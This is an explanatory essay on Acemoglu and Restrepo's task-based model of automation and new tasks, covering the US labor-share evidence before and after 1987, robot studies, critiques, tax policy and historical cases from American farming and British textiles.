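# Acemoglu and Restrepo's task framework: whether new tasks will offset AI displacement

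## How automation removes tasks from workers and new tasks give them work

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, model whether and how the demand for labor recovers when machines take over work that people used to do. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) reject the common view that any technology that raises productivity ends up raising the demand for labor as well. They argue that wages grew quickly in the past because other technologies gave people new work while automation took old work away. By their estimates, this balance broke down in the United States after 1987.

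### Tasks and the labor share

In the model, a task is a unit of work needed to make a good or service, and either people or capital (machines and software) can do it. The tasks in making a shirt include designing it, extracting the fibers, spinning them into yarn, weaving or knitting the yarn, and dyeing the cloth. The firm also needs accounting, marketing, transport and sales.

Economists had usually skipped this level of detail. The older approach treats output as a function of total capital (K) and total labor (L), Y = F(A_K K, A_L L), where A_K and A_L measure how productive each one is. New technology can enter such a function only by raising A_K or A_L, which makes capital or labor better at everything it does. But a welding robot moves welding from people to capital without making welders more skilled or other machines more productive. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo point out in *Tasks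 at work* (2025) that in the standard older models, a technology that favors skilled workers widens inequality but always raises the real wages of unskilled workers too. That is hard to reconcile with several decades in which the real wages of less-educated Americans stagnated or fell. Other economists had modeled production as tasks before, beginning with Joseph Zeira in 1998, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's main addition was the creation of new tasks.

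The 2019 version places all tasks on a line from N − 1 to N, so its length is always one. The higher a task is on the line, the greater people's advantage over machines. Capital can do every task up to a point I, and firms use it for those tasks because it is cheaper. People do the rest. Automation is technology that lets capital do a task people did before, so it raises I. A new task is one that did not exist before and in which people have the advantage over machines. Adding one raises N. Because the line's length is fixed, raising N also removes an old task at the bottom that capital was doing.

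The position of I and N determines the task content of production, which the model writes as Γ. This is the share of tasks that people do rather than capital, adjusted for how productive each is at them. The labor share, the part of value added that goes to workers, is then

s_L = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × ((R/A_K)/(W/A_L))^(1−σ)]

Here W is the wage, R is the rental rate of capital (the price of using a machine for a given time), and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily a producer can make up for less of one task with more of another. For shirts, σ is presumably low, since extra marketing does little to make up for less sewing. If σ is below 1, a rise in wages increases the labor share, because firms still need the tasks that people do and have to pay more for them. If σ is above 1, firms shift away from those tasks so strongly that the labor share falls.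 At σ = 1 the two effects cancel. Every task then takes a fixed share of spending, the price term drops out, and the formula reduces to s_L = N − I, the length of the part of the line where people do the tasks.

In the older approach Γ is a constant, so only relative prices can move the labor share. Here technology moves it directly.

### Four effects on the demand for labor

The wage bill, or total pay to workers, equals value added times the labor share, which is the fraction of value added that workers receive. A new technology can change the wage bill by changing either one, and Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish several channels through which this happens.

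When capital takes over tasks from people, the demand for labor falls, which is called the displacement effect. Automation also lowers costs and so raises output, which increases the demand for labor in the tasks people still do. This is the productivity effect. New tasks raise the demand for labor directly, through the reinstatement effect, and also have a productivity effect of their own. In an economy with many industries, there is also a composition effect, because the demand for labor changes when activity moves between industries that spend different shares of their value added on labor. If automation makes a capital-intensive industry cheaper and customers shift their spending there, the demand for labor falls a little further, but it rises if spending shifts toward a labor-intensive industry.

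Automation always lowers the labor share of the industry that adopts it, whatever the value of σ. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, shows why price effects cannot reverse this fall. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the newly automated tasks become cheaper and take up a smaller part of total cost, which only softens the fall. The effect on the labor share of the whole economy is harder to establish, because wages and the mix of industries also change. Automation can raise or lower the wage bill, because labor receives a smaller share of a larger output. New tasks always raise the wage bill, because they increase both labor's share and output.

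A change in the wage bill can come from a change in wages, in the number of jobs, or in both. The split depends on how readily people enter or leave work when pay changes, and the 2019 model does not specify this response.

### A worked example and so-so automation

The size of the cost saving determines the outcome, and we can calculate how large it has to be. Suppose σ = 1, the supplies of capital and labor are fixed, and people do 60% of tasks, so the labor share is 60%. If a new machine takes over another 5% of all tasks, the labor share falls to 55%.

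Suppose that the machine does these tasks 20% more cheaply than people did. Output rises by roughly the share of tasks automated times the natural logarithm of the cost ratio: 0.05 × ln(1/0.8), or about 1.1%. The wage bill is now 55% of a slightly larger total, and it falls by about 7%. The owners of capital receive about 14% more. Now suppose instead that the machine does the same tasks at a tenth of the cost. Output rises by about 12%, and the wage bill rises by about 3%, although the labor share has fallen to 55% exactly as before. (These figures value the saving at the wages and rental rates that held before the change. With a fixed stock of capital the rental rate climbs as capital takes on more tasks, which takes roughly half a percentage point off the output and wage-bill results.)

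Automating a small fraction of tasks cuts the wage bill by that fraction divided by the labor share, and raises it by that fraction times the log of the cost ratio. The wage bill grows only if the log of the cost ratio exceeds 1 divided by the labor share. With a labor share of 60%, workers must cost more than about 5.3 times as much as the capital that replaces them. This threshold rises as automation reduces the labor share, reaching about 12 times when the labor share is 40%.

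New tasks, by contrast, can raise the wage bill without a gain in output. If they raise the share of tasks that people do by 5 percentage points, the labor share goes from 60% to 65%. That alone raises the wage bill by about 8%, and the gain in output raises it further.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like the machine with the 20% saving "so-so." These technologies replace workers but save little cost, so their productivity effect is too small to make up for displacement. The saving can be small partly because the machine is only marginally better than a person, and partly because the labor it replaces was already cheap. *Beware the Mediocre Robots!*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes that a mediocre robot harms workers more than a superb one, because both remove the same job but only the superb one creates enough wealth to raise the demand for labor elsewhere.

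Acemoglu's own examples are automated telephone customer service and supermarket self-checkout. Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* reports an interview in which Acemoglu described the kiosks of the time as slow and prone to getting stuck. Shoppers also do the scanning and bagging themselves, so the store saves partly by using its customers' time. Acemoglu thinks firms install such machines anyway because a small private gain is enough for them and they do not count the loss to displaced workers. He said hype and the hope of learning something useful for later also motivate them.

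He also expected much better kiosks within 10 or 15 years. In the model, once capital has taken over a task, improving the machine further displaces nobody and only adds to output. In the example, if the machine that at first saved 20% later cost a tenth as much as the original labor, the wage bill would rise from 7% below its starting point to 3% above it. A technology can therefore stop being so-so, and its harm to workers can be temporary, if it keeps improving.

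### Evidence from industrial robots

Industrial robots weld, paint, assemble and package without a human operator, which makes them an unusually clear example of automation. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated the effect of these robots on 722 commuting zones, local labor markets that together cover the continental United States. The paper measured each zone's exposure by combining the growth of robot use in 19 industries with each industry's share of local employment, so a zone with many car plants has high exposure.

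Simply comparing exposed and unexposed zones could mislead, because an industry may buy robots in response to another problem, such as a wage dispute, that also affects employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted US exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. The part of US adoption that follows the European pattern is more likely to come from advances in the technology.

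Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this lowered the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77% in the average commuting zone, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. These local losses overstate the national ones because cheaper goods from a zone that uses robots benefit buyers everywhere. Using a model of trade between zones to account for these gains, they estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by about 0.42%.

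The exposed zones showed no unusual trends between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread. Other kinds of capital and information technology had no negative effect on jobs or wages, as one would expect if displacement, rather than investment in general, causes the harm. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on the trade model, and neither captures new tasks that might arise elsewhere in response. The effect is also modest, since a fourfold increase in robots over 14 years reduced national employment by a fraction of a percentage point.

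European results look different. *Robots and employment evidence from Italy* (2020) also compares local labor markets and reports no harm to total employment. The estimate for manufacturing employment alone is negative, but weak or insignificant after controls for trade and information technology. Workers already in manufacturing did not lose on average. They stayed longer with their firms, and those who stayed earned somewhat more, while new entrants to the labor force increasingly went to industries with fewer robots. Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* (2015) summarizes a comparison of 14 industries in 17 developed countries. That comparison likewise associates robots with higher productivity and wages and no significant change in total hours, though robots may threaten low- and middle-skilled workers.

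Studies of individual firms often find that those that adopt automation expand their workforce. This is weaker evidence against displacement than it seems because, as Restrepo notes, an adopting firm with lower costs should grow relative to its competitors, so comparing the two groups cannot show how overall employment changed.

Employment is a poor test of the framework, because the net effect on jobs depends on cost savings that these studies don't observe directly. The framework is therefore consistent with both the job losses in the US and the absence of losses in Italy. The labor share is a better test, because the framework predicts that automation always lowers it. In US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robot adoption goes with a lower labor share and higher value added. Most of the firm-level studies that Restrepo reviews also report a falling labor share among adopters.

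### Does cheaper production have to raise wages?

The worked example's gloomier result depends on holding the stock of machines fixed. If automation makes capital more profitable, people have a reason to save and build more of it, and they may continue until its return falls back to its original level. In that case, the gains from automation must go to something other than a higher return on capital.

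The argument is at least as old as a 1965 book by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, whose derivation Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) retells. Let one unit of a good require a hours of labor and b units of capital. With a wage w, an interest rate r and a price of 1, competition brings cost into line with price:

wa + (1 + r)b = 1

Firms take up a new technique only if it produces a unit of output for less than 1 at the current wage w and interest rate r. Competition then drives the cost back up to 1. If saving holds r constant, w must rise, even though the new technique uses less labor and more capital.

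This overturns the earlier result for the machine with the 20% saving. With a fixed rental rate, the wage has to rise by about 2% to absorb the saving. The capital stock grows by about 25%. The labor share still falls to 55%, but output grows by about 11%, which more than compensates workers for their smaller share. On these assumptions, so-so automation lowers wages only until investment catches up.

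Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, generalized the argument to many goods and many kinds of workers. They conclude that new technology will raise the average wage if the prices of investment goods fall relative to those of consumer goods, as they appear to have done in the data, and that it is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. According to the working-paper version, Caselli and Manning (2017), these results require constant returns to scale, competitive markets and a constant interest rate. Wages can fall if firms gain market power, or if the gains go to the owners of some other scarce input, such as a rare earth needed to build robots. The results compare one settled state of the economy with another and do not describe the years in between. They also do not rule out lower wages if machines can replace people in everything, since labor would then no longer be scarce.

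The economist Ben Moll disputed the constant interest rate in a comment on the Digitopoly post. He wrote that he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo were working on a model in which the result does not hold because the supply of capital is less than perfectly elastic, meaning that savers provide more of it only for a higher return. The supply of particular machines may also be less than perfectly elastic for some years. About two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it, and Acemoglu and Restrepo use this in their study of US labor markets to justify assuming that the price of robots rises as more are supplied. How long capital takes to become cheap again is an empirical question, and a decade is a large part of a mid-career worker's remaining working life.

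The other reply is that, even if the assumption holds, the result concerns only the average wage. In Restrepo's version of the model, capital has a constant cost, as in the objection, and workers differ in their skills. Automation can still lower the real wages of the group whose tasks it takes over, if those workers cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost savings are modest. Those who do move compete with the workers already there, which spreads part of the loss to groups whose own tasks were not automated. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the country. Between 1980 and 2016, the wage of a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. This comparison cannot show what happened to the average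 wage, so it does not refute Caselli and Manning's main result.

Caselli and Manning accept that some groups, even a majority of workers, can lose. In their model, everyone gains only if workers can choose their occupation freely or the government taxes the winners to compensate the losers. Free choice is a reasonable approximation for people starting their careers, but a much worse one for a 50-year-old welder.

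## What the US data show about new tasks before and after 1987

No statistical agency counts the tasks that machines take over each year or the new tasks that people begin to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer both from the labor share. In their model, an industry's labor share can change only through the relative prices of labor and capital or through the task content of production. They estimate how much of each industry's change comes from prices and treat the rest as a change in task content.

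### Inferring tasks from the labor share

For each industry they calculate

change in task content = Δ ln s_L − (1 − σ)(1 − s_L)(Δ ln W − Δ ln R − g)

Δ ln is roughly a percentage change, and g is the growth of labor's productivity relative to capital's. Acemoglu and Restrepo set σ at 0.8, and g at 2% a year before 1987 and 1.5% afterward.

Suppose an industry's labor share falls from 60% to 57% in a decade, a drop of about 5%. Over the same decade, wages rise by 20% relative to the rental rate of capital, and labor's productivity rises by 15% relative to capital's. Labor has in effect become 5% more expensive, which should have raised the labor share by 0.2 × 0.4 × 5%, or 0.4%. The labor share fell instead, so the formula gives a change in task content of about −5.5%.

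Because σ is close to 1, the price correction is small and the remainder is nearly the whole change in the labor share. The results are therefore similar for values of σ from 0.6 to 1.2, but the remainder also includes the effect of anything else that moves the labor share.

To separate displacement from reinstatement, Acemoglu and Restrepo average each industry's remainder over five-year windows. They count a negative average as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement, then add up each across industries, weighting each industry by its share of the country's total pay. The data cover 43 industries for 1947–1987 and 61 for 1987–2017.

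Acemoglu and Restrepo apply this decomposition to the wage bill divided by the population. The productivity effect is therefore the growth of output per person from any cause, including more people having jobs.

| Percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 | −1.17 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 | −0.86 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 | −0.22 |
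| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 | −0.12 |

The composition effect and the effect of prices together add about 0.1 percentage points a year in both periods.

Displacement and reinstatement almost exactly canceled before 1987. Afterward, displacement exceeded reinstatement by 0.35% of the wage bill a year, or about 10% over 30 years. But slower growth in output per person accounts for about three quarters of the slowdown in wage bill growth. The shift in task content accounts for most of the rest. About two thirds of that shift comes from faster displacement and one third from weaker reinstatement, so the shortfall of new tasks explains only about a tenth of the slowdown. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary for general readers, describes the later reinstatement effect as "much smaller," although it fell by about a quarter.

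These are accounting shares, so we cannot infer from them how the wage bill would have grown with less automation. Automation also raises output, and less of it would have reduced the productivity effect as well as the displacement.

Displacement was strongest in manufacturing, where it reduced the wage bill by about 1.1% a year, or 33% in total, between 1987 and 2017. The falling relative price of manufactured goods reduced the manufacturing wage bill by another 40%.

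Using 1987 as the dividing year also calls for some caution, because the underlying statistics switch industry classifications that year and much of the weakness came later. The wage bill per person hardly grew after 2000.

### Checks against other measures

If the remainder reflects tasks, it should be lower in industries that automated more and higher in those with more new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this across the 61 industries for 1987–2017. Where the share of routine jobs, such as clerical and production work, was 10 percentage points higher in 1990, the change in task content by 2017 was about 4% worse for labor. The change was also worse in industries that adopted more robots. Where the share of new job titles was 10 percentage points higher, the change was about 16% better for labor. It was also better in industries with more "emerging tasks," which workers report as increasingly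 important in their jobs.

The result for new job titles holds up after controlling for whether an industry is in manufacturing, but the result for routine jobs shrinks to about 2.4% and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

These correlations make it likely that the remainder partly reflects automation and new tasks. They are weak evidence of how large that part is, because each measure on its own explains less than a fifth of the differences between industries. They also cover only the later period, so they cannot confirm that anything changed around 1987.

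### How a steady flow of new tasks can look like a slowdown

The split between displacement and reinstatement requires a further assumption, that an industry either automates or adds new tasks within a five-year window, but never does both. Consider an industry that does both, in two successive windows:

- New tasks add 2% and automation removes 1%. The remainder is +1%, which counts as reinstatement of 1%.
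- New tasks add 2% and automation removes 1.5%. The remainder is +0.5%, which counts as reinstatement of 0.5%.

Measured reinstatement has halved even though the flow of new tasks has not changed. The opposite error is also possible, because in an industry where automation dominates, a fall in the number of new tasks would look like faster displacement.

The net change in task content does not depend on this assumption, so neither does the finding that the balance broke down. The finding that new tasks became scarcer does depend on it and is much less certain. Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the calculation with yearly changes instead of five-year averages. Both effects became larger and the pattern stayed the same, but an industry can also automate and add new tasks within the same year.

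The change from 43 industries to 61 also affects the comparison. Fewer gains and losses cancel out within finer categories, so measured displacement and reinstatement should both grow even if the actual amounts stay the same. This would exaggerate the rise in displacement, and the true fall in reinstatement could be larger than measured.

### Counting new work directly

The best test is to look for new work directly. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) did this in *New Frontiers*, using the index of job titles with which the US Census Bureau classifies what people write on their census forms. The bureau adds a title once it is distinct and common enough. The team compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that merely reworded old ones. The titles they counted as new include "Technician, fingernail", added in 2000, and "Solar photovoltaic electrician", added in 2018.

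Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60% of US workers in 2018 were in specialties that had entered the index since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. But the bureau does not report how many people hold each title, so they assumed that if a tenth of an occupation's titles are new, a tenth of its workers do new work. They compared this method with individual records from 1940 and found that employment in new titles rises with the share of new titles, but less than one for one. The 60% is therefore a rough figure. It also doesn't subtract work that disappeared, which the index cannot show because the bureau rarely deletes old titles.

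The kind of new work changed as well. Between 1940 and 1980, new work was spread across the pay scale much as existing work was. After 1980, far less of it arose in middle-paid construction, transport, production and clerical jobs. New professional specialties made up for this for college graduates, while most of the replacement work for people without a college education was in low-paid personal and health services.

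To find out where new work comes from, the team matched the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. A patent counts as automation if it resembles the tasks workers carry out, and as augmentation if it resembles what the occupation produces. Augmentation means technology that makes the occupation's output better or more varied and so may create demand for new expertise. A patent for an automatic mail-processing machine resembles the tasks of mail handlers, while one for a method of repairing fingernails resembles the output of nail technicians.

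Automation and augmentation patents largely affect the same occupations. The correlation between them is 0.63 for 1940–1980 and 0.74 for 1980–2018, though some of this may be because the two are hard to tell apart. If automation and augmentation occur in the same occupations, they probably occur in the same industries too. This is strong evidence against the assumption that only one happens in an industry at a time.

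However, the patent evidence, like the 2019 results, points to a slowdown in new work. Before 1980, occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained new titles about 2.7% faster per decade, compared with about 1.2% after 1980. Automation patents were associated with slower employment growth after 1980, but the earlier relationship is weak and uncertain. To test whether the patents cause these changes, the team used breakthrough inventions to predict patents two decades later. Augmentation still produced new titles and more employment, and automation still reduced employment.

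This is useful support because it does not rely on the labor share. But the estimates measure the response to additional patents, and a weaker response to a larger number of patents could still produce as much new work as before. The team also warns that its measures are too coarse for definite conclusions about the change between the two periods. New work continued to appear. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, occupations with changing job titles or tasks accounted for roughly half of the growth in employment from 1980 to 2015.

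Trade and demographic change also influence new work. After 1990, occupations exposed to Chinese competition gained fewer new titles than others, though the same occupations had shown no such pattern in the previous two decades. Occupations gained more new titles when changes in the population's age structure raised demand for them. Besides removing jobs directly, trade may therefore have contributed to weaker reinstatement.

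A follow-up, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), replaces the assumption about titles with what individual workers wrote on their forms. It uses the complete US censuses of 1940 and 1950 and confidential survey answers from 2011 to 2023. According to a summary from MIT's Stone Center (*What makes new work different from more work?*, 2026), 18% of US workers in the recent survey years held jobs introduced since 1970. The 60% estimate starts 30 years earlier, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is a reason to suspect that the older method overstates new work, which it would if a typical new title has fewer workers than a typical old one.

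People who do new work are younger and more educated than other workers, even within the same detailed occupation and industry. They also earn more than similar people in existing work. This wage premium persists after they enter the new job, but it is smaller for older specialties. The team attributes the decline to the spread of expertise that was scarce at first. If this is right, a steady labor share requires a continuing supply of new specialties, because the premium for each one shrinks over time.

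### Which workers gained and lost

New tasks help a worker displaced by automation only if that worker can get them. Acemoglu and colleagues extended their comparison of 500 groups of US workers to include new tasks. Between 1980 and 2016, if a group had 10% more new tasks, its wage rose by 8.5% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person rose by 26%. A 10% loss of tasks to automation went with a 12% lower relative wage, so a group with that loss would need about 14% more new tasks to make up for it.

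Automation and new tasks together account for 67% to 84% of the differences in wage growth between groups and 53% to 68% of the differences in employment. Technologies that make skilled workers more productive at everything they do, the explanation in older models, account for at most a few percentage points of the wage differences.

The groups that gain often differ from those that lose. In the 2019 data, industries with larger displacement or reinstatement effects also came to employ a larger share of college graduates. Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret this as a sign that automation mostly replaced less-skilled workers and that new tasks mostly went to more-skilled ones. The shift of new work toward the professions after 1980 fits this interpretation. Many workers could therefore end up worse off even if displacement and reinstatement balanced across the whole economy.

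The comparison of groups starts in 1980 and looks at relative wages. It supports the claim that new tasks raise demand for the workers who get them, but it cannot show whether the creation of new tasks slowed.

### Other explanations of the falling labor share

The estimate of a 0.35% net loss a year is right only if the remainder reflects tasks alone. The labor share fell in many industrialized countries after about 2000. The decline was steepest in the US, where Autor and colleagues put it at about 6 percentage points, or 10%. Economists have proposed several causes unrelated to automation.

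Market power is the most serious rival explanation. A firm that can charge well above its costs pays a smaller share of its value added to workers, even if people and machines do the same tasks as before. If firms raise prices from 10% to 20% above cost, the labor share falls by about 8%, nearly as much as the net loss of task content between 1987 and 2017. Employers who can hold wages below what workers add to output also lower the labor share. The economist Simcha Barkai argued in 2020 that capital's share of US income had fallen along with labor's, while profits beyond the normal return on capital had grown. In a competitive economy, automation should raise capital's share. Barkai's result depends on an estimate of the return that investors require, which other economists dispute.

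Acemoglu and colleagues include markups in their comparison of the 500 groups and find that changes in markups played a smaller role than automation and new tasks. This only partly answers the objection. If higher markups reduced everyone's pay in the same proportion, they would lower the labor share without changing relative wages, and the comparison would miss them. The 2019 paper offers further evidence: industries with larger changes in task content, in either direction, also had faster growth in output and productivity. New technology should have this effect, but there is no obvious reason why higher markups would. However, the link with productivity is weaker after controls for trade and manufacturing.

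Offshoring is harder to separate from automation because both take tasks away from American workers. The economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin identified offshoring in 2013 as a leading explanation for the US decline. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that industries with more offshoring lost more task content, but the relationship between robots and task content remains about as strong when they control for offshoring and Chinese imports. Their displacement figure still includes offshoring's contribution.

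Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued in 2014 that cheaper machinery led firms to use more capital and less labor. Cheaper capital reduces the labor share only if σ is above 1, but Autor and colleagues describe a general consensus among macroeconomists that it is below 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo also considered whether general improvements in the productivity of labor or capital, with no change in task content, could have caused the observed changes in labor shares. They calculated that total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital cannot explain, would have had to grow several times as fast as it did.

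Sales may also have moved toward very large firms that need little labor for each dollar of output, as David Autor and other economists argued in 2020. An industry's labor share can then fall even if no firm changes how it works, and this looks the same as automation in industry data. The two explanations overlap if the large firms need little labor because they automated earlier, since their growth is then one way automation reduces the labor share.

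## Why new work does not follow automation automatically

The imbalance that opened up after 1987 might correct itself. The best argument that it will is in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). Their 2019 model takes the arrival of automation and new tasks as given, but in the 2018 model inventors work on whichever of the two pays better.

### How automation can limit itself

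Automation tends to raise output by more than it raises wages, so labor becomes cheaper relative to what it produces. This makes inventing machines to replace workers less profitable and inventing new tasks for people more profitable. Suppose a worker does a task for $100 and a new machine could do it for $90. The inventor can charge firms up to $10 for the machine. If automation elsewhere then makes labor 5% cheaper, the worker costs $95 and the inventor can charge only up to $5. Suppose another inventor could replace an old task that a machine does for $110 with a new task that people do for $100. That invention saves $10 before labor gets cheaper and $15 after.

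Each wave of automation therefore reduces the reward for further automation and increases the reward for creating new tasks. If this effect is strong enough, the economy returns to a balanced path on which automation and new tasks keep pace with each other and the labor share is stable. The adjustment only requires wages to rise more slowly than productivity while automation is ahead, not to fall.

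Whether the old balance returns depends on why automation outpaced the creation of new tasks, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper and their summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research center.

| Cause of the imbalance | Labor share in the long run |
|---|---|
| Several automation technologies happen to arrive close together | Returns to its old level |
| Automating becomes permanently easier relative to inventing new tasks | Settles at a lower level |
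| Capital stays so cheap relative to wages that firms automate every task | Falls to zero |

When people do no tasks, Γ is zero in the labor share formula, so labor's share of income is also zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo tentatively think the recent decline in labor's share in many advanced economies is more likely to reflect a lasting change in how easy it is to automate tasks relative to creating new ones than a temporary imbalance between the two. If they are right, the economy would stabilize, but workers would not regain the share they had lost.

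The self-correction also requires people to have an advantage in whatever new tasks inventors create. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which lost their work to engines and never found any other. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks, but their model assumes this advantage without explaining it. They also warn that schools may adapt too slowly to prepare people for the new tasks, and that inequality may stay higher if those tasks favor skilled workers.

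### Why firms may automate too much

Even a stable economy can automate more than is good for society. Firms automate when a machine costs less than the wage, but automation benefits society only when the machine costs less than the worker's opportunity cost, which is the value of what the worker would otherwise do. Bargaining and other frictions can keep wages above that value. If a worker earns $25 an hour and would otherwise do something worth $18, a machine that does the job for $22 saves the firm $3 an hour but costs society $4.

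Taxes can make the problem worse by favoring equipment over labor. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the US taxes labor at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of this decline came from depreciation rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner. Congress made an immediate full deduction permanent in 2025, so the gap between the labor and equipment rates has probably not closed.

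The gap between labor and capital taxes matters most for so-so automation, which may be profitable only because of the tax code. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital, and that adopting them would raise employment by 4% and the labor share by 0.8 percentage points. The labor share in nonfarm private business fell by 7 points between 1980 and 2017, about nine times as much, so taxes are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

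Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, objects that firms already deduct wages in full when they pay them, so an immediate deduction for equipment only gives capital the same treatment. This is correct for the firm's own tax bill. But workers also pay income and payroll taxes on their wages, while an immediate deduction removes the firm's tax on an investment that just breaks even. Watson also cites estimates by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that put labor taxes only slightly above capital taxes in 2018. Those are averages over all capital, whereas the decision to automate depends on the tax on one more machine.

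The economist Eric Zwick makes a more serious criticism in a comment published with the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. They calculate ideal tax rates by assuming that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as strongly as the supply of labor, with an elasticity of 0.65. An earlier study of depreciation incentives estimated the elasticity for capital at between 6 and 14. If capital is that responsive, a high tax on it would do much more damage. Zwick also doubts that recent taxes favor capital much more than those of 1981–1986 did. If he is right, taxes cannot easily explain why automation outpaced the creation of new tasks after 1987.

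Other explanations concern the people who develop technology. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that leading firms expect to earn more from automating expertise than from creating new tasks. They also blame an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is to build machines that can exceed all human capabilities. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that governments now do less to fund research. US federal spending on research and development fell from nearly 2% of GDP in the mid-1960s to less than 1% by the late 1990s, which left private firms with more say over the direction of research. These explanations are plausible, but Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledged in the tax paper that economists had yet to measure how much they matter.

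### The example of American farming

Farming, which Quartz (2026) calls the starkest case, is the usual example of automation that ended well. The number of self-employed and family farmworkers in the US fell from 7.6 million in 1950 to about 2.1 million in 2000, and the rest of the economy absorbed the workers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo examine an earlier phase, when horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced manual work. Between 1850 and 1910, labor's share of farm value added fell from 33% to 17%, as displacement would predict. Although farming then made up about a third of the economy, overall demand for labor still rose. Activity moved to industry, which spent a larger share of its value added on labor. Industry's labor share also rose, from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890, as new jobs appeared in farm equipment factories, cotton mills and offices.

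A hypothetical economy with only farming and industry illustrates how large these effects can be. Farming shrinks from a third of value added to a fifth. The labor share of the whole economy starts at about 42%. The fall in farming's labor share lowers the overall share by 5.3 percentage points, the rise in industry's labor share raises it by the same amount, and the shift from farming to industry adds another 5.1. The overall share rises to about 47%, even though farming's own labor share has halved.

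The farm figures are an imperfect measure of mechanization. A draft of the 2019 paper dates the whole decline to 1850–1870, years that include the Civil War and the end of slavery, which changed how Southern farms paid for labor. Farm owners and their families also did much of the work, and their earnings probably do not count as wages. Some of the apparent gain from the move to industry may therefore come from people leaving self-employment for wage jobs.

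Labor was scarce and expensive in 19th-century America, so machines that replaced it had a larger productivity effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this helps explain why wages there rose alongside mechanization.

Farm mechanization helped to cause the move from agriculture to industry, but it did not guarantee that industry would be more labor-intensive or that its labor share would rise, as both turned out to be the case. Acemoglu and Restrepo find no comparable shift after 1987. Activity moved from manufacturing to services, but the two have similar labor shares, so the composition effect was small. Other industries also did not add enough new tasks to make up for displacement in manufacturing.

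### The argument of *Power and Progress*

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, also an economist at MIT, extended the argument to a thousand years of history in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. They use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the belief that higher productivity raises wages by itself. Their case against it has three premises:

1. Higher average productivity need not raise employers' demand for one more worker.
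2. Even if it does, workers need bargaining power to get a share of the gain.
3. The people who hold power influence which technologies firms develop.

From an employer's side, the displacement effect appears in the decision whether to hire, which depends on what one more worker would add rather than on average productivity (output divided by the number of workers). Suppose a factory with 100 workers installs machines and makes the same output with 10. Average productivity has risen tenfold, but if an eleventh worker would add nothing, the factory has no reason to hire one.

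The premise about bargaining power goes beyond the basic task model, in which competition between employers determines wages. One of the book's examples is the cotton gin, patented in 1794, which separates cotton fibers from seeds. It made cotton growing in the American South far more profitable and raised planters' demand for labor, but the laborers were enslaved people and gained nothing.

If the premise about power and technology is true, the self-correcting force in the 2018 model is weaker than it looks. Cheap labor encourages inventors to create new tasks only if those inventors respond to labor costs. It has less effect on firms that automate for other reasons.

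### British textiles and the long pause in wages

The British textile industry is a good test because it combined rapid technical progress with great hardship. In the late 18th century, spinning machines made yarn cheap, which raised demand for handloom weavers. The power loom then automated weaving. The weavers' earnings fell by about two thirds in the early 19th century, and their number fell from roughly 240,000 around 1820 to about 40,000 by 1850. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers in the factories that replaced home weaving were closely monitored and had little autonomy.

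The power loom was not the only cause of the fall in earnings, much of which came before these looms were common. The historian Duncan Bythell argued in 1969 that handloom weaving was easy to learn and that too many people had entered the trade. In the US, the economist James Bessen found, machines took over 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century. The number of weavers still grew, because people bought so much more cloth once it was cheap.

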